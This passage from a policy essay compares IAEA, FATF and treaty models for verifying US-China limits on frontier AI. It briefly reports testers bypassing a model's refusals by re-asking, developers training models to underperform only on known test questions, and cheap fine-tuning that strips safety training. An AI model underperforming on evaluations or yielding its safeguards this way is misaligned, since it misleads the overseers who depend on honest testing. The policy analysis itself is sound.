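The choice between limiting raw ability and requiring safeguards would affect the two countries differently, and each government would have reason to prefer the rule that was harder on the other's models. A limit on raw ability would affect American companies first, because their models are ahead. A safeguards rule would be harder on Chinese developers who publish their weights, since monitoring, filters and limits on users all depend on controlling access to the model, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer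 software for AISI's testers, but they could get past the refusals by asking again.

### What the exchange of methods would give away

Even the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could reveal secrets. A good cyber test is partly a list of weaknesses that its designers know how to exploit, and a realistic simulated network may resemble the networks they defend. The June executive order keeps the American cyber benchmark secret partly because a published threshold could show what American agencies consider a serious attack. A biology test can show a reader who wants to cause harm which steps are hard and what help would overcome them. Singer would therefore keep the prompts and the specialist knowledge out of the exchange.

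A second danger is that a developer who has seen the questions can cheat by training a model to answer them badly or to refuse only those requests. To guard against this, the two governments could agree on the test conditions while each writes its own secret questions. The agreed conditions would cover how many runs to make, how much compute to allow, which tools the model may use and how to count a run that fails for technical reasons.

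There is a small American precedent for sharing a method without the secrets behind it. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret setting. The agency also worked with Anthropic on a filter that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and an industry body is passing the method on to other developers. But those developers are mostly American, and they are not bound by a treaty that they might try to evade.

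### Whether the two sides fear the same things

The strongest evidence of agreement on the Chinese side is the second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025. It grades risks and covers cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of human control, all of which an American safety researcher would recognise. The GCSP article of July 2026, an opinion piece, goes further, claiming that nobody disputes four risks: cyber escalation, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and loss of control. It also notes that South Korea, the Chinese committee and an American draft bill all use a threshold near 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models.

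This evidence is weaker than it seems. Officials could use the same compute threshold to choose which models to examine and still disagree completely about what would make one dangerous. Persuasion is a shared concern only in general terms, because the two governments would disagree about examples. The American executive order deals mainly with cyberattack, so the two governments' formal pre-release processes cover fewer of the same dangers than their published concerns do. In May Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, but the results both countries published in September did not include one.

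Motives are harder to judge than documents. Singer and colleagues think many of the experts in China's network are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but the government probably backs the network mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. They found that the government's immediate priority was economic growth. The American government has similarly put its own lead first.

Officials could find out how far the agreement goes without either side showing the other a secret model. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each test DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that both can already download, for a danger both governments recognise, and write down their verdicts before comparing them. If the verdicts differed, the institutes could compare their budgets, number of runs and scoring until they found the reason.

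## What members would gain and what would happen to violators

A shared assessment of a model would change little unless governments had a reason to join the agency and something to lose by breaking its rules. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear technology and can report a state that breaks its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council. These incentives would be weaker for the United States and China, which need no technical aid and can each veto Security Council penalties.

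### Inspection in return for technology

In return for accepting inspectors, states without nuclear weapons got confirmation in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of their right to civilian nuclear energy, and a commitment from members to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. Under the IAEA's statute, a member that wants a research reactor, for example, describes the project to the agency's Board. The agency can send experts to examine the plans, arrange for another member to supply the fuel, and help find a lender. It then applies safeguards to whatever it has supplied.

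This aid is modest, and few governments would open their plants to foreigners for it alone. Access to reactors and fuel has been a stronger inducement. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporters, has required customers without recognised nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a supplier has some leverage over its customer for decades. But in 2008, under American pressure, the exporters made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. India put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards and kept its weapons. A country with a large enough market could probably win a similar exception from an AI agency.

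### What an AI agency could offer

An AI agency could offer members chips, access to restricted models, help with safety, or a share of the wealth that AI produces. Of these, chips are the most like nuclear fuel, because few companies make them and most countries have hardly any. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with the processors AI needs. The United States and China together hosted 49 of the regions with these processors, and the rest of the world hosted 52.

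Unlike a reactor, a chip doesn't need refuelling, so a government that broke the rules after delivery would keep its chips and lose only the next generation. Rented computing would give the agency more leverage, since a provider can cut off a customer the same day. For that reason, many governments would hesitate to run their hospitals and tax offices on it. Access to restricted models is just as easy to withdraw, and it is most valuable in cyber defence, where a country without the best model may learn of a flaw in its networks after its attackers do.

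Safety help would be the cheapest benefit to offer members. The agency could train testers, warn members of newly found weaknesses and lend staff after an accident. Withholding this help would be a poor way to put pressure on a violator, though, because withholding a warning would also expose the violator's neighbours and trading partners.

A share of AI's benefits is the vaguest offer. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a UN roadmap that would pair a common framework for testing frontier models with fairer access to the technology. It would be hard to agree on how much to share, since much of the profit belongs to American companies, whose government rejects a global body.

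The benefits offered to other members would not mean much to the United States or China. Each would instead gain the other's restraint, and perhaps help in keeping dangerous models away from everyone else.

### Competing with free models

Governments can already download strong models for free, without accepting inspections, because Chinese developers publish the weights of models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agency could ask for inspections only in exchange for something its members cannot get free. That leaves access to the best closed models, which were still ahead of the best open ones in cyber ability in July 2026, and the computing power to run either kind on a large scale.

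Gomes argues that open models are one of the main ways for countries without advanced chips to have AI of their own, because smaller versions run on ordinary servers. Restricting these models without offering an alternative would lead people to use them secretly. American chip controls have already led to some smuggling. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

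Keeping weights secret does not fully protect a model either. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for under 20 cents. He proposes an institution somewhat like the IAEA, supported by checks built into the chips. Beijing would view those checks with the same suspicion as it viewed Nvidia's H20.

China could make membership more valuable by no longer releasing its strongest models. But it would give up a source of influence in developing countries, and it would be asking those countries to accept inspection in exchange for models they used to get free.

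A country with no AI data centres would give up almost nothing by joining and might gain computing power, training and a vote, but its membership would add little to anyone's safety. Countries with money, cheap electricity and large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, would matter more to an agency, but they can negotiate for chips directly with Washington and have commercial secrets to protect. Others might stay out for the reason India gave in 1956, that the controls would fall on countries that had started late.

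### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute sets out the steps that follow a violation. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the word "shall" makes most of these steps legally required.

1. Inspectors report the violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state is in non-compliance, and calls on it to put matters right.
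3. The Board reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state still does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance, as Fisher (2023) notes. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that an overseer be able to see what someone is doing, demand an explanation and impose consequences. The IAEA can do the first two, within limits, but can hardly impose consequences.

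In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) explains that the IAEA's Board can report a state if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. A government that keeps inspectors out can therefore be in breach even if nobody proves what it is hiding. Carlson adds that the Board should find diversion more likely than not and has to investigate any reasonable explanation, so it can't treat a lack of information as proof of guilt. An AI agency would need a similar rule, because it would be very hard to prove that a particular training run took place inside a closed building.

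The procedure can be slow. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Council until September 2026, almost 15 months later. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, credits the Board with "patience and prudence" for waiting. The delay was longer than the 12 months a cheating country needed to catch up in Gan's imaginary pause on AI development.

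### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Carlson counts six states that the IAEA Board had found in non-compliance by 2022. Romania's new government exposed its predecessor's violation, and the UN Security Council took no action on Syria. The cases of Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran had larger consequences.

Enforcement against Iraq succeeded, but only after the country had lost the Gulf War. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without discovering that scientists there were secretly working on enriching uranium. The programme came to light after the Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors almost unlimited access. The agency's Board found Iraq in non-compliance that July. Inspectors had the main weapons plants destroyed, and by early 1994 the agency had removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material.

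The failure at Tuwaitha led the Board to approve the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Until then, inspectors had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct. The protocol helps them check whether it is also complete. A state must also declare research that uses no nuclear material, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site.

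More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, but no state has to accept one. Iran applied its protocol from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 without ratifying it.

An AI version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol would give inspectors the right to visit undeclared data centres, chip factories and research groups. The IAEA took six years to agree on its protocol after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, so an AI agency would do better to have these powers from the start. Washington and Beijing would probably find them the hardest powers to grant.

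### North Korea and Libya

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In February 1993 the Director General asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the resulting waste. North Korea refused, then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal. China abstained and opposed sanctions.

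The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had done their job by detecting the violation early, but the governments they reported to could not agree on a penalty.

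The IAEA missed Libya's nuclear weapons programme. American and British intelligence services discovered that Libya was buying centrifuge equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. After secret talks with the two governments, Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its weapons programmes. In March 2004 the IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance, but it reported the case to the Security Council only for information and praised Libya's cooperation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya that year.

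Libya disarmed quickly and peacefully. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry called the earlier deal a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. A government deciding whether to confess to a violation now has that example to consider.

### Iran

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work. When Iran refused, the Council imposed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States, one of the states offering that relief, left the deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first continued to comply, as the agency's reports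 confirmed. Iran gradually abandoned the limits as American sanctions tightened.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports 19 votes in favour, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site, according to the German broadcaster DW. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

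The United States joined the bombing nine days later. In late June, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). By November, the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the undamaged facilities. Then the Board passed another critical resolution, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again.

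The Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto them. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

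Before the bombing, the agency had accounted for 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. The agency can no longer verify where the uranium is. An Iranian spokesman blames the alleged non-compliance on the attacks. The attacks explain much of the agency's loss of access since the bombing, but they cannot explain failures dating from 2019.

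Military attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also deprived other governments of their best information about the country's uranium. A Chinese official who had to provide a list of data centres might well remember that the targets included sites Iran had declared to inspectors.

### The veto and the replies to it

The prospect of Russian and Chinese vetoes has so far shielded Iran, which has no veto. The United States and China could use their own vetoes to shield themselves, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

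In 1986 the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment against it over Nicaragua. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on its claims in the South China Sea, and nobody has made it comply. If an AI agency reported that either government had hidden a forbidden training run, the Security Council could not punish that government, because it could veto any sanctions.

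If one side broke an American-Soviet arms treaty, the other could stop complying too. Negotiators never relied on the UN Security Council to punish violations. When Russia suspended New START, for example, the United States responded in kind and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Under an AI agreement, the side that had complied would respond to a violation by resuming training.

The threat to resume development has two weaknesses. First, the honest side must keep chips, engineers and power supplies ready so that it can resume quickly, but a cheat could use the same resources to move faster. Second, if a government had stopped because it feared losing control of its models, resuming would bring back that danger, so its rival might doubt that it would carry out the threat.

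Negotiators can also design a penalty that takes effect unless governments vote to stop it. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a party could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China dispute the sanctions' validity, so even an automatic penalty depends on countries willing to apply it. In an AI agreement, permission to import chips could lapse every six months unless both governments renewed it.

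Trade disputes offer better evidence that outside pressure can get great powers to change their policies. If a country loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and does not comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate with tariffs, and the loser cannot veto it. President George W. Bush dropped tariffs on steel in December 2003 after a WTO ruling and a European threat to tax $2.2 billion of American goods. China ended its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after losing a case.

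When a WTO panel ruled in 2022 against steel tariffs that the United States had justified on grounds of national security, the United States refused to remove them. Both the United States and China would surely regard frontier AI as a matter of national security.

### Peer review and public lists

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. She bases her proposal on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it operates without a treaty. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its standards to some 200 countries and territories.

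FATF members agree on recommendations, such as requiring banks to know who their customers are. Experts from other countries then study each country's laws, spend about two weeks there questioning officials and bankers, and grade both the rules and how well they work. The members discuss the draft report before publishing it. A country with serious failings usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with an agreed plan to fix the failings. Members also apply countermeasures against the worst cases on a "black list", such as North Korea and Iran.

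Most of the cost of grey-listing comes from foreign banks, which ask more questions, delay payments or drop customers in the listed country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

Wagman calls the system "far from perfect" but credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification. In her AI version, panels of public and private experts would judge companies and states by results, since detailed technical rules would be obsolete within months. Those that passed would gain market access. She considers an understanding between Washington and Beijing essential, but thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, similarly suggests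 that the G7 could start such a body for AI and expand it later.

The FATF has had mixed results with great powers. It put Russia on its first blacklist in 2000, when Russia wanted foreign capital. Russia passed a law against money laundering the next year, got off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. In 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended its membership. But FATF members decide by consensus, and by late 2025 they had not put Russia back on a list, despite Ukraine's requests.

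FATF reviewers criticised the United States in 2006 and 2016 because people could hide behind anonymous companies there. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their real owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. China strengthened its own law in 2024, five years after a critical review.

Peer review seems to influence great powers when they want something from the other members or already see some benefit in reform. Those who fail it mainly risk losing access to dollars and Western banks. Under an AI version, they would risk losing access to advanced chips and cloud services, which American companies dominate. That threat might make a data-centre operator in Malaysia comply, but China would have less to lose and the United States almost nothing.

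### Four designs

| Design | Who decides | What members gain | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | A board of member states | Technical help and a vote | Loss of help; Security Council sanctions | American opposition; vetoes |
| US-led body open to China | The founders, chiefly Washington | American models and chips | Loss of access | China would doubt its neutrality |
| Two-power commission | Both governments, by consensus | The other side's restraint | The other side stops complying | Either side can block it |
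| Certification backed by trade | Reviewers, then each country's trade officials | Markets and chips | Import and export bans | Too costly to use against the two powers |

A UN agency would have the widest appeal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. Without the United States, a UN agency could train evaluators and write standards, but it could not inspect the American companies that build many of the strongest models.

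A US-led body could start sooner because Washington would not have to wait for a treaty. The IAEA began in a similar way, but Soviet diplomats helped write its statute before it opened. Chinese officials would probably want a similar role, which they would not have if they were invited to join after others had written the rules. They also have their own World AI Cooperation Organization as an alternative.

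The START treaties on long-range missiles provide a model for a two-power commission. Wasil and colleagues describe regular, confidential meetings of diplomats, officers and technical experts, with special sessions at either side's request. These meetings settled disputes under the 1991 treaty. But Russia stopped attending the New START meetings after October 2021, and the commission could not make it return. A commission would suit limits that Washington and Beijing place on themselves, but it would give other countries no say in risks they also face.

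In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an international organisation certify countries, not companies, if their rules and enforcement meet a common standard. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and, as in Belfield's plan, could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

Aviation already has a similar arrangement. In 2021 American regulators downgraded Mexico's oversight of air safety, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. Such a penalty works when the country imposing it has a much larger market than the country being punished. But few governments could ban American software or Chinese manufactured goods without serious harm to their own economies.

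Governments could combine these designs by having a commission check the limits that the United States and China accept, and using certification for everyone else. Other countries would object to the double standard, as West Germany and Japan did in the 1960s, and would probably ask for chips in return for accepting it.
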